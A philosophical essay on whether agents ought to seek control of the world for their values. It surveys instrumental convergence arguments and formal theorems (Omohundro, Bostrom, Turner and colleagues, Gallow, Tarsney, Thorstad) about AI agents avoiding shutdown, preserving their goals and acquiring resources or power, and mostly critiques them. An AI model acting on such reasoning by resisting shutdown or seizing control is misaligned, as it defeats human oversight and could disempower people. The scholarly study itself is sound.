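# Whether an agent should seek to control the world for the sake of its values

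## Means, ends and control of the world

Whether an agent should seek to control the world for the sake of its values is a question in ethics and in the theory of practical reason, which studies how to decide what to do. An agent here is anything that acts on what it wants, usually a person but sometimes a state, a company or a machine. The question arises because control seems useful for almost any aim. Someone who wants to end malaria or keep a dying language alive would find the work easier if nobody could stand in the way. *Values and control*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that valuing something also means valuing the ability to get it, so an agent with any values at all will prefer to have as much control over itself and the world as possible. The post allows one exception, an agent whose overriding wish is to interact with the world as little as it can.

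That conclusion is much stronger than its premise, and whether it follows depends a good deal on what "control" and "should" mean. An example helps to distinguish the meanings. Ruth wants the world's old forests to survive, even if she never sees one again, and she has no interest in the timber. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) notes that some people likewise find untouched wilderness valuable for its own sake. Loggers, ranchers and several governments stand in Ruth's way, but they would not if she controlled the world.

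### Terminal and instrumental value

Ruth's wish for the forests to survive is a terminal value, something an agent wants for its own sake. Her wish for a ban on logging roads is an instrumental value, which she holds because she expects the ban to help the forests. The usual way to tell them apart is to keep asking why. Ruth wants to ban the roads because loggers use them, and that matters to her because the forests would be lost. When the only answer left to "Why does that matter?" is "it just does", the value is terminal.

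*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007), an essay on decision-making, starts with the example of someone who wants chocolate. She has to drive to the supermarket to get it and needs her keys to open the car, so she puts them in her pocket. Then she hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, and she takes the keys out again. Nobody in her position would still want to drive there, because the drive was only a means of getting chocolate.

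People handle this well in practice and badly in theory, Yudkowsky thinks, partly because English has one word for both attitudes. A man wants to save his sister's life and wants to give her penicillin. A first attempt at a definition would be that instrumental values depend on their consequences and terminal values do not. But if saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, her brother would not save her, and it would be silly to infer that he had only ever valued her life as a means. So Yudkowsky drops English and describes a decision system with four elements:

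- a list of possible outcomes (the sister lives, the sister dies);
- a list of possible actions (give penicillin, withhold it);
- a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome (1 if she lives, 0 if she dies);
- a conditional probability function, which states how likely each outcome is given each action (with penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it 0.3).

The system then works out the expected utility of each action. It multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

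EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A), summed over all outcomes O.

Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3, so the system picks penicillin. The black hole is not a problem here, because "she lives and the Earth is destroyed" is a separate outcome with its own utility.

Utility belongs to outcomes, while an action has only expected utility, which derives from the utility of the outcomes it may lead to. Although both are numbers, they are different quantities, and Yudkowsky regards substituting one for the other as the kind of error that would stop a computer program from running. Even if seeking control has the highest expected utility for Ruth, she may not value being in control at all.

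Because actions in this simple system lead directly to outcomes, instrumental values appear only once the model includes chains of causes. If an intermediate state tends to lead to the outcome an agent wants, however the agent reached that state, a planner can save effort by aiming for that state first. Yudkowsky treats instrumental value as only a planning shortcut, which a sensible planner drops when the intermediate state would not lead to the outcome. A driver who needs to get into her car, for example, does not tear off the door with a steam shovel. The shortcut also depends on factual beliefs. Someone who wanted to give his sister penicillin would stop wanting to if he came to believe that it causes pneumonia, though what he wanted for her would not have changed.

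Control of the world may be the best candidate for such an intermediate state. The claim that a few means of this sort serve very many different terminal values is called instrumental convergence. Control is subject to the same limits, though. If Ruth could win it only through a war that burned the forests down, she would be in the same position as the driver with the steam shovel.

One reader of the essay objected that "terminal" might mark only the point where an agent stops calculating. A chess program looks some moves ahead and scores the position it reaches, but that position isn't special. Human lives, unlike chess games, have no final position to score. Another reader answered that a terminal value is a fact about what the agent prefers, however far ahead it looks. That seems right about the concept, but it is less help to a person trying to find out which of her own wants are terminal,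 a task Yudkowsky himself calls error-prone.

Many writers call terminal values "intrinsic" values, which can mislead. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues for separating the distinction between ends and means from the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. Ruth wants the forests for their own sake, but whether they are good in themselves is a separate question, and someone could agree with her on either point while disagreeing on the other.

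### Influence, power and control

Influence is any effect of an agent's choices on how the world goes, however small or shared. A person who signs a petition, for example, has some influence. Power is the ability to bring about whichever of a range of outcomes the agent turns out to want.

Social scientists have mostly used "power" in a narrower sense. Max Weber, quoted in Who Rules America's *Studying Power*, defined it as the chance of a person or group to realise their own will even against the resistance of others. The political scientist Robert Dahl treated power as a relation between people, and in *The Concept of Power* he sought a definition precise enough to rank United States senators by their power over legislation. Both definitions require a second person, whereas in the wider sense someone who can dam a river or leave it alone has power over the valley even if nobody lives there.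 The political theorist Keith Dowding distinguishes "outcome power", the ability to help bring outcomes about, from "social power", the ability to deliberately change other people's incentives.

*Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) sets out the political philosopher Brian Barry's way of distinguishing power from getting what one wants. Barry defines "luck" as the probability of getting what one wants without trying, and "decisiveness" as how much trying increases that probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old forests have a 0.30 chance of surviving if Ruth stays at home and a 0.50 chance if she devotes her life and savings to nature reserves. Her luck is 0.30 and her decisiveness 0.20. Her power is a separate measure of how much opposition she could overcome. It increases with the number of other, less friendly arrangements of people's preferences in which her efforts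 would still make a difference. On this account, if Mexico's interests tend to match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

Control of the world, at the far end of this scale, is influence so great that no other agent can prevent the outcome the controller chooses. In Barry's terms, the controller would prevail whatever everybody else wanted. Almost all actual control falls well short of that. Kearns, in *Control*, says that an agent controls a state of affairs to the degree that the agent's wanting it makes it probable and causes it by the normal route, not by a fluke. Such control can vary in how reliable, fine-grained and extensive it is. A landowner with one well-fenced valley may have reliable, fine-grained control over every tree in it, but her control does not extend far.

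It also matters who has control. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and so would a democratic world republic. Because Bostrom uses "agency" broadly, a world in which all advanced cultures had come to hold the same values would also be a singleton.

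These are three different situations for Ruth. As dictator she controls the world. As one citizen of the republic she does not, because control belongs to the republic and she has one vote, and the other citizens may prefer cattle. In the world of shared values she is lucky, in Barry's vocabulary, since the forests may be safe even though she has no more power than she has today. If she changed her mind and wanted the forests cleared, they would be cleared under her dictatorship but would remain in the world of shared values, because her wishes did not protect them there.

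Lukes and Haglund distrust the way some theorists use the distinction between luck and power. Dowding had described capitalists as "systematically lucky", since elected governments look after their interests without their having to act. Lukes and Haglund reply that governments do so because their electoral prospects depend on how capitalists behave, so capitalists constrain politicians simply by doing business as usual. When one group benefits year after year, they think, unequal power is the likely explanation, and calling it luck treats it as if it were not a political matter. This is a good objection to Dowding's use of the distinction, but not to the distinction itself. It also shows that an agent that never has to act may still be powerful. If ministers spared the forests for fear of what Ruth's supporters would do at the next election, those supporters would have power even if they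 did nothing.

### Five things "you should seek control" can mean

Someone who tells Ruth that she should seek control of the world might be making any of these claims:

1. Control would be useful to her.
2. She has some reason to seek it.
3. Seeking it is the best course available to her.
4. Rationality requires her to seek it.
5. Morality requires her to seek it.

Each claim on the list can be true while the next one is false, as Ruth's case shows. But the claims are easy to confuse, and *Values and control* comes close to confusing them. It concludes from the usefulness of control that an artificial agent will always have an incentive to increase its control, whatever its values.

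On the same invented figures, if the forests would certainly survive under Ruth's control, having control would be very useful, since it would raise their chances from 0.30 to 1. But a thing can be useful to have without there being a reason to pursue it. If nothing Ruth did could bring her any nearer to control, trying would leave the forests' chances at 0.30, and she would have no reason to try for their sake. The reason could also be missing in a second, more disputed way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a person who has reason to improve college policy but can do so only by killing the old don who vetoes every change. Some philosophers deny that this person has any reason at all to kill the don. Others say that he has one, and that mentioning it sounds odd only because the reasons against are so much stronger.

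Now suppose Ruth has a one per cent chance of winning control, and failure would leave the forests no worse off than if she did nothing. Their chance of survival if she tries is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.30 = 0.307. That is higher than the 0.30 from doing nothing, so she has some reason to try. But it is far below the 0.50 that she gets from nature reserves, so trying is not her best course. Similarly, a person who ought to take a job in Alaska has some reason to fly there, but she ought not to fly if the ticket costs more than the job would pay and a merchant ship offers free passage.

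If the chance of winning control rises to 40 per cent, the attempt yields 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.58, and it is the best thing Ruth can do for the forests. But if she has good grounds for believing that the chance is still one per cent, and so carries on with her reserves, she violates no rational requirement. Rational requirements, as philosophers generally use the term, concern whether an agent's attitudes fit together, and hers do. The same is true of the drinker in the encyclopedia's example, who mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin and mixes it with tonic. The drinker is badly wrong about the world, but her intention still fits her desire and her belief.

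Even if Ruth knew the true odds, it is not clear that declining would be incoherent. According to the same entry, philosophers largely agree that a person violates some requirement if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. Ruth does not believe that control is necessary, because the reserves give the forests an even chance without it. Some philosophers consider this test too narrow because it ignores means that would help but are not necessary, and she might fail a broader test.

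Finally, suppose Ruth fully intends to save the forests and is convinced that only an immediate bid for control will save them. As long as she keeps that intention and that belief, coherence requires her to intend the bid. This remains true even if the bid involves poisoning a city, though morality plainly does not require the poisoning, and nearly everyone would say morality forbids it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a madman who wants a nuclear war and knows which button will start one. His attitudes are coherent when he intends to press it. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, makes the general point that one ought not to take the means to an end if those means would be wicked or crazy.

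One claim on the list can also be true without another because morality might require something of a person whose own values give her no use for it. According to what philosophers call a value-based theory, what people have reason to pursue depends on what is worth pursuing, so a man who doesn't care about forests could still have a duty to protect them.

The main question is which of the five claims are true, of which agents, and in what circumstances. The claim that seeking control of the world is sometimes correct is easy to confuse with the claim that it is obligatory. A single case of an agent whose values and odds make the attempt its best course would establish the first claim. The second needs a principle under which an agent that declines is either incoherent or failing in a duty, and the principle has to hold for agents whose values and prospects differ a great deal. Somebody could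 accept any number of cases in which the attempt would be correct and still reject every such principle. The judgement that Ruth would never succeed is about feasibility, so it bears on whether she should try to gain control, but whether she should want control if it were on offer is a separate question.

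## Why control looks useful for almost any goal, and what has been proved

Of the five claims someone might make to Ruth, the claim that control would be useful to her has the longest history. Thomas Hobbes made a version of it in chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651), where he defines a person's power as his present means of obtaining some apparent future good. Strength, eloquence, money, reputation and friends all count as power. The definition doesn't specify the good, so people who want quite different things can find the same means useful.

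In chapter 11 Hobbes adds that all mankind has a restless desire for power after power that ends only in death, and that greed is not always the cause. Someone content with moderate power still cannot be sure of keeping the means to live well that he has now unless he acquires more. Even kings, who have the most power, work to secure it with laws at home and wars abroad. Similarly, Ruth might buy a valley because she loves its trees, then buy the valley upstream because its owner could dam the river. This argument about security applies only when other people could take things away, whereas the argument from usefulness would apply even to someone alone on an island.

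### Omohundro and Bostrom on convergent means

Most recent work on the question concerns artificial agents, because nobody can assume that a machine wants what people want. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", which are tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to avoid harm, to keep one's utility function from being changed, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He also discusses exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions.

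Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its standard formulation. Instrumental values are convergent when "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in many kinds of situation. He infers that such values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His candidates are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, and having better technology and more resources. He does not list power itself, though most of the items are ways of getting or keeping it. Bostrom combines this with his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. An agent that wanted only to calculate the decimals of pi would still have a use for energy and computers.

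*Instrumental Convergence*, a recent statement from If Anyone Builds It by defenders of the idea, compares agents with drivers, who have many different destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel. The comparison works well for modest amounts of resources. But control of the world is more like owning the oil wells, and the comparison doesn't suggest that drivers would want that.

Bostrom argues that an agent could have reason to acquire large amounts of resources if doing so took little effort. Once an agent can build a spacecraft that copies itself, it can settle a large part of the observable universe with one successful launch, so even a small benefit from the extra resources would justify expanding. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still spend them on stronger defences or on calculating how to use the planet better. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips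 could keep checking that it had made 32, as long as checking used up nothing it cared about. How much control such easily satisfied values call for is a separate question. Bostrom also states exceptions. Expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack the technology to do it easily, or for agents whose rivals already hold the resources. Where an agent is unsure whether it has powerful rivals, he thinks that nobody yet fully understands the strategic considerations. These exceptions cover a great many agents, since almost all agents so far have had rivals and limited means.

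Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing philosophical accounts are adequate. The formal work described below mostly avoids this problem by using expected utility.

### The best of a larger set

Underneath all these arguments there is a simple piece of mathematics. Suppose Ruth can now choose any option in a set A, and more power would let her choose from a larger set B, which contains everything in A and some further options. Then, whatever her utility function U is,

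max U(x) over B ≥ max U(x) over A.

She can pick anything from B that she could have picked from A, so the best option in B is at least as good as the best in A. This is true whether she wants forests or cattle. But B may be no better for her than A, because her favorite option in B may already be in A.

Estimating the gain requires an assumption about how good the options are likely to be. Suppose that each option's value to the agent is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The best of n options is below x only if every one of them is, which has probability xⁿ. The expected value of the best option is therefore

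∫ (1 − xⁿ) dx, from 0 to 1, = n/(n + 1).

One more option raises this by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which shrinks quickly as n grows. The last column of the table shows what the agent has left after subtracting 0.01 for each option it obtains.

| Options | Expected value of the best | Gain from one more option | Value after paying 0.01 per option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.083 | 0.65 |
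| 9 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.81 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.00 |

Going from one option to nine adds 0.40, and the next ninety add only 0.09. If acquiring each option subtracts 0.01, nine is the best number to have, and an agent that acquired 99 would lose everything it gained. The result that more options are never worse applies when acquiring them subtracts nothing, so it doesn't show how many an agent should acquire when each one does.

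It can also fail when other people react to someone's having the options. Suppose Ruth raises a private army to guard her reserves, which increases her options from nine to 99. Frightened neighbouring governments close their borders to her, reducing the value of everything she might do by a fifth. Her expected best is now 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.79, down from 0.90 with nine options and no army. The inequality still holds, but it doesn't apply here because the new set of options doesn't include her old ones. For example, she can no longer buy a valley while her neighbours trust her.

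Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, use the same reasoning to argue that resources are never detrimental, since they can only add to an agent's options. In their model the universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions. Because acquiring resources can itself use resources, they define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions that may use resources but eventually replaces them and brings in new ones. Their example is solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. They prove that if an agent doesn't care what happens in some region, it can add a cheap lunch there to its plans without doing any worse, provided the cheap lunch uses only resources its other plans leave idle.

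They conclude from the model that a powerful agent would leave an inhabited region alone only if it valued the state of that region for its own sake, and would trade with the inhabitants only while trade brought in more than taking things by force. Much of this assumes that the agent uses up little in taking resources. If the inhabitants can fight back, or if other regions stop trading with an agent that robs people, then taking resources causes the agent lasting losses and the proof no longer applies.

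### Two rooms and a shutdown state

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known theorems on the subject in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. A reward function R assigns a reward to each state, and a policy is a rule for what to do in each state. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The optimal policy collects the largest discounted total, and V*(s, γ) is that total for an agent starting in state s.

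In their main example, the agent starts at a junction with three exits. One leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. The other two lead to rooms from which it cannot return to the junction. Each room has two states, and the agent can move back and forth between them. In the right-hand room it can also stay in either state for as long as it likes, but in the left-hand room it can stay in the lower state but not the upper one.

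Turner and colleagues measure power, in the wide sense of being able to achieve many different goals, by how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent had no influence over starting there. The total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so the factor in front converts it into something like an average reward per step.

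If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, as in the table above, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets that state's reward forever, whatever it is. In the right-hand room, the agent can pick the better of two states and stay there, so the power is 2/3. These values match n/(n + 1) for one option and for two. The lower state of the left-hand room has a power of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.61 when γ is 0.5. This is less than 2/3 because the agent can collect the upper state's reward only every other step, even when that reward is the larger one.

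All of these figures depend on the uniform distribution. An observer who was certain that the agent wanted only to be shut down would have to assign the most power to the shutdown state. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a result that did not depend on one distribution. They take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and check which state has more power, or which action is optimal, under each shuffled version. They say that something holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever reward function they begin with, at least as many shuffled versions support it as contradict it. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because it allows a tie.

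At least as many reward functions favour going right as favour going left. Suppose a reward function assigns 1 to both states in the left-hand room and 0 everywhere else, so that going left is best. Swapping the two rooms' rewards makes going right best. Turner and colleagues prove that the same swap turns every reward function that favours going left into a matching one that favours going right. Some reward functions that favour going right have no such match, because the agent can stay in the upper state only in the right-hand room.

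A simpler case shows how few reward assignments can favor shutdown. Suppose an agent has to end up permanently in one of three states, either shutdown or one of two others that it can reach only by carrying on. Three different rewards can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and carrying on is optimal in the other four. If there were 99 other states instead of two, shutdown would be optimal in only one assignment in a hundred.

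Turner and colleagues' most general theorem covers agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. If the long-run patterns of behaviour available in one part of the environment include a copy of those available in another, plus others, then for most reward functions it is optimal to end up in the first part. Such agents therefore tend to avoid any state they can never leave, including shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which touching a ghost ends the game. For most reward functions, an optimal player stays alive, even though most of those functions have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

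The paper acknowledges its limits. Its theorems concern optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas most real tasks are only partly observable and learned behaviour is seldom optimal. They count every shuffle equally, although some may be much more likely in practice. The paper also describes an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. It conjectures that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but acknowledges that there is not yet a formal understanding of when seeking power means disempowering others. In the proved results, the agent avoids a dead end, which does not require taking anything from anyone.

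### Randomly chosen desires

Wanting to have something is different from wanting to pursue it, as Ruth's case showed. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow thinks that Bostrom fails to distinguish the two in his thesis. Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take, even ignoring the chance of failure. He adds that the usefulness of power is trivial if "power" means an ability to pursue one's ends without sacrificing anything, since even birthday candles are useful if getting them requires no sacrifice. If power means having more options, it isn't always useful, because more options take longer to choose from and may make other people resentful.

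Gallow then asks what an agent would choose. His example is Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are completely unknown. He treats her desires as a random draw from all possible desires and assumes that every possible world has the same expected value for her. He also assumes that her satisfaction with a world is as likely to exceed that value by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount, and that learning how much she likes one world gives no clue to how much she likes another.

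In a single choice between two acts, this procedure makes Sia's desires equally likely to favour either act, however the decision is set up. For example, she is as likely to prefer seizing a power station as leaving it alone.

With three or more acts, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. An act with one certain outcome may be very good or very bad by her standards. The expected utility of an act with many possible outcomes is an average, so it is more likely to fall near the middle and less likely to be the highest. If her desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. This square root is 1 for a certain outcome and 1/2 for four equally likely ones. In Gallow's illustration, three acts with different spreads have chances of about 38, 33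 and 29 per cent of being chosen. He also proves that when there are n acts, each has a chance of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or 25 per cent when there are three. The bias is therefore small, and it has no clear connection with power. For example, making herself more intelligent may leave more to chance, since Sia cannot know what her more intelligent self will do.

When one choice leads to another, Gallow finds two further biases. The first is towards an agent keeping her present desires, which agrees with one of Bostrom's conjectures. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, since accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, disputes this, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The second bias is towards acts that give her more choices later. Gallow finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. In *Instrumental Convergence?*,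 a draft of the same work, he wrote that more plans begin with an act that opens up more choices, but that such an act also leaves more to chance, which works against the second bias. He had no idea which effect would be stronger in a particular case.

The even odds in the two-act case count less against Bostrom's claim than they seem to. Resources are worth acquiring for the choices they make possible later, and a model of a single decision leaves those choices out. When Gallow includes them, he finds a tendency that resembles the one Turner and colleagues proved.

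The disagreement is about what the agent can care about. Gallow lets Sia have desires about how she gets somewhere as well as where she ends up. If she loves calculating pi, she may not want to stop in order to seize other people's resources. Turner and colleagues, like Benson-Tilsen and Soares, use models that leave out such desires. The larger-set argument also leaves them out, by assuming that an agent with control still has all the options it had without control. Ruth could control the world and leave a certain valley alone, and the valley would look just as it does now. But if she hates the idea of ruling over people, then "leave the valley alone as its ruler" and "leave it alone as a private citizen" are different options. Taking control gives her the first but removes the second, so her options with control no longer include all those she had without it, and the inequality doesn't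 apply to her.

### When power can rank the options

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), written partly in reply to Gallow, Tarsney defends what he calls a "non-trivial grain of truth" in the claim that power is convergent. His agents move through decision trees, where some branches depend on choices and others on chance. Each strategy produces a lottery, which gives the probability of each final outcome, and an agent in a stronger position can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney treats the agent's utility function as random, but under weaker assumptions than Gallow's: all ways of shuffling the utilities among the outcomes are equally likely, no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and the agent is almost certain not to value all outcomes equally.

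Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery that another offers, and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the position with the wider range. It may not, because the extra lotteries may be of no use to it. But if the wider range extends beyond the narrower one in every direction, almost every such agent will choose it, because whatever the agent prefers, it can shift a little more probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get there. Tarsney thinks survival usually fits this description approximately, since a destroyed agent has only one lottery left. Money and energy may fit it too, though he admits this requires much idealisation.

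Few real choices are like this, because most ways of gaining one ability mean giving up another. Having more options on one side doesn't by itself make agents more likely to choose it. In one of Tarsney's cases, an agent can go up or down. Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, which give the same outcomes, in order, probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 go up, and those with the opposite preference go down, so an agent with random preferences is equally likely to do either.

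He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what random agents will choose. The proof compares a veto with a boost when there are ten possible outcomes. The veto lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The boost lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that assigns a utility of 1 to nine outcomes and 0 to the tenth gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto and about 0.92 from the boost. An agent that assigns 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest gets about 0.11 from the veto and 0.25 from the boost. Neither kind of influence can be ranked above the other without some information about the agent's goals. For example, someone who only wants to avoid the worst outcome for the forests might prefer a veto over logging, while someone who wants one particular plan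 carried out would prefer the boost.

The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so it could have the effects of both the veto and the boost, and no position could offer a higher expected utility. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good, because a small change in the available lotteries changes expected utility only slightly. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. In a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up goods such as a quiet private life, it may predict little. He also makes exceptions for agents that can already expect to do very well without more power, and for cases where seeking power has very large downsides. The last exception matters a great deal, and his model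 doesn't determine how large those downsides are.

One agent can gain power without another losing any. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, in his sense. When people want different things and won't defer, he expects power to be at least partly rivalrous. Control of the world is rivalrous by definition, so people could not all have it in the way the diners all have power over the pizza.

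### Thorstad on usefulness and pursuit

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of the thesis have proved something much weaker than they need. He separates three claims:

- goal realisation: some instrumental values would improve an agent's prospects of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations;
- goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue some such values;
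- catastrophic goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom infers in one sentence that because certain means would help agents achieve their goals, agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad gives the counterexample that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent has many goals, and a means that serves one of them may damage the others. Thorstad also points out that most people pursue some money and some power, but very few try to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because they expect to fail, and partly because most of them find the prospect unappealing.

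Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that even a state that seeks power need not destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about people who live elsewhere. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to picturing an agent as a single optimiser with one overriding goal, and argues that having many values keeps intelligence adaptable in an unpredictable world. But having many values is not enough to block the argument, because a utility function can combine any number of them, and control might serve the combination very well. For the objection to work, some of those values have to count heavily enough against taking control.

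The debate about artificial agents then turns to faulty design. An agent whose makers gave it slightly wrong values, such as too great a fondness for people drinking green tea, would be misaligned but no threat. Thorstad argues that catastrophe would require a much worse flaw, in which the agent gives far too little weight to human disempowerment or has another goal strong enough to override that weight. He accepts that training sometimes instils the wrong goal, as when a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys instead. But he doubts that such errors will become that serious in systems that understand moral reasons. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, since an agent can state a moral objection correctly and still act against it.

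His main target is the theorem of Turner and colleagues. He first argues that a proof that agents avoid shutdown would help to explain why an agent bent on disempowering humanity would be hard to stop, but would not show that agents are bent on this. Power, as the theorem defines it, is just a good position from which to pursue one's goals, whatever those are, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

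In his next example, the Dreamland Problem, he replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states. The agent can get from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the same theorem most reward functions make it optimal to go there. If each state in Dreamland stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep, then anyone who accepts the result could easily make dangerous agents safe by offering them Dreamland. One could reply that a clever agent would see that all these states are much the same and value them about equally. But that reply gives up inferring behaviour from the number of states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

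Finally, Thorstad questions what the shuffles have to do with any actual agent. Suppose that an agent assigns the following values to the eight states in the original example:

(3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1).

In the list (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1), the 3 is the value of shutdown, the first 0 is the value of the junction, the next three numbers belong to the left-hand room and the last three to the right-hand room. An agent with these values will shut itself down. Swapping the values of shutdown and the last state gives (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), which favours going right. Swapping shutdown with one of the left-hand states instead gives (2, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 1, 1), which favours going left. Thorstad agrees that most shuffles of the values favour avoiding shutdown. But the agent acts on the values it has, so the shuffled versions don't affect its decision.

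The shuffles would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad doubts this for agents that learn their values. He assigns 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Someone could have those numbers reversed, but he doesn't think he avoided this by mere luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more shuffles that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

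### What the theorists can reply

The best reply to the Dreamland Problem is to count outcomes as different only when an agent could care about the difference. A thousand ways of counting sheep may count as one outcome for almost everybody, while control over cities, rivers and forests makes many different outcomes possible. This reply seems right, but it gives up part of the theorems' appeal, which was that they were supposed to hold without any assumption about what agents value. Saying that the differences between forests matter more than the differences between sheep requires such an assumption.

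A defender can reply that the shuffles measure how much an agent's values would have to rule out before it stopped favouring power, and were never a forecast about a particular agent. Thorstad's scruples keep him from robbing the bank, but without them the robbery would look like a good plan, as the thesis implies. On this reading, convergence is a default, much like Omohundro's drives, which are tendencies that persist unless something counteracts them. Tarsney adds that a random agent is no more likely to dislike power for its own sake than to like it, so allowing for such attitudes may leave the overall tendency in place. He also notes that people who worry about a catastrophe don't need near-certainty, because a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be reason enough.

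This is a good defence of caution about agents whose values nobody has checked, particularly if they could come close to absolute power, but it is much less useful for deciding what an agent with known values should do. Ruth knows that she cares about forests, and presumably about other things, such as her friends and not having people shot. The number of possible agents who would choose differently has no bearing on her choice. Even for unknown agents, the dispute is now about how reliably upbringing or training produces scruples strong enough to outweigh the attractions of power, which we can't settle by counting shuffles.

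### Which of the five claims the proofs reach

The proofs establish that control would be useful under certain conditions. If control took no effort or resources to gain, if it left the agent's existing options as they were, and if the agent cared about outcomes and didn't object to being in control, then having it could never make things worse by the agent's own standards. For nearly all such agents it would make things better, unless what they want would happen anyway.

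These results give some support to the claim that an agent has a reason to seek control. Tarsney's result about risk implies that an agent with any real preferences would accept a small enough risk for a large enough expansion of what it can do, provided it can do something to improve its chances. The philosophers who deny that anyone has even a slight reason to kill the old don would also reject the step from "this would serve my ends" to "I have a reason to do it". No theorem about expected utility refutes their view, because the theorems assume that serving the agent's ends is what counts.

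Whether seeking control is an agent's best course depends on what it would lose by trying, and the theorems either assume it would lose nothing or leave the loss unspecified. They come closest to showing that seeking control is best when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, poor prospects without it and no values that weigh against taking it. They don't show that most agents are in that position.

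The theorems do not show that rationality requires an agent to seek control. They assume that agents maximise expected utility and work out what such agents would tend to choose. If the assumption is correct, an agent makes a mistake when it passes up its best option, but its best option may be to keep nature reserves. Most shuffled versions of a reward function favour control, but this does not require any particular agent to seek it. Nor can the proofs show that morality requires seeking control, because they contain no moral premise and apply equally to an agent that wants to save whales and one that wants to hunt them.

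## Which values call for control of everything

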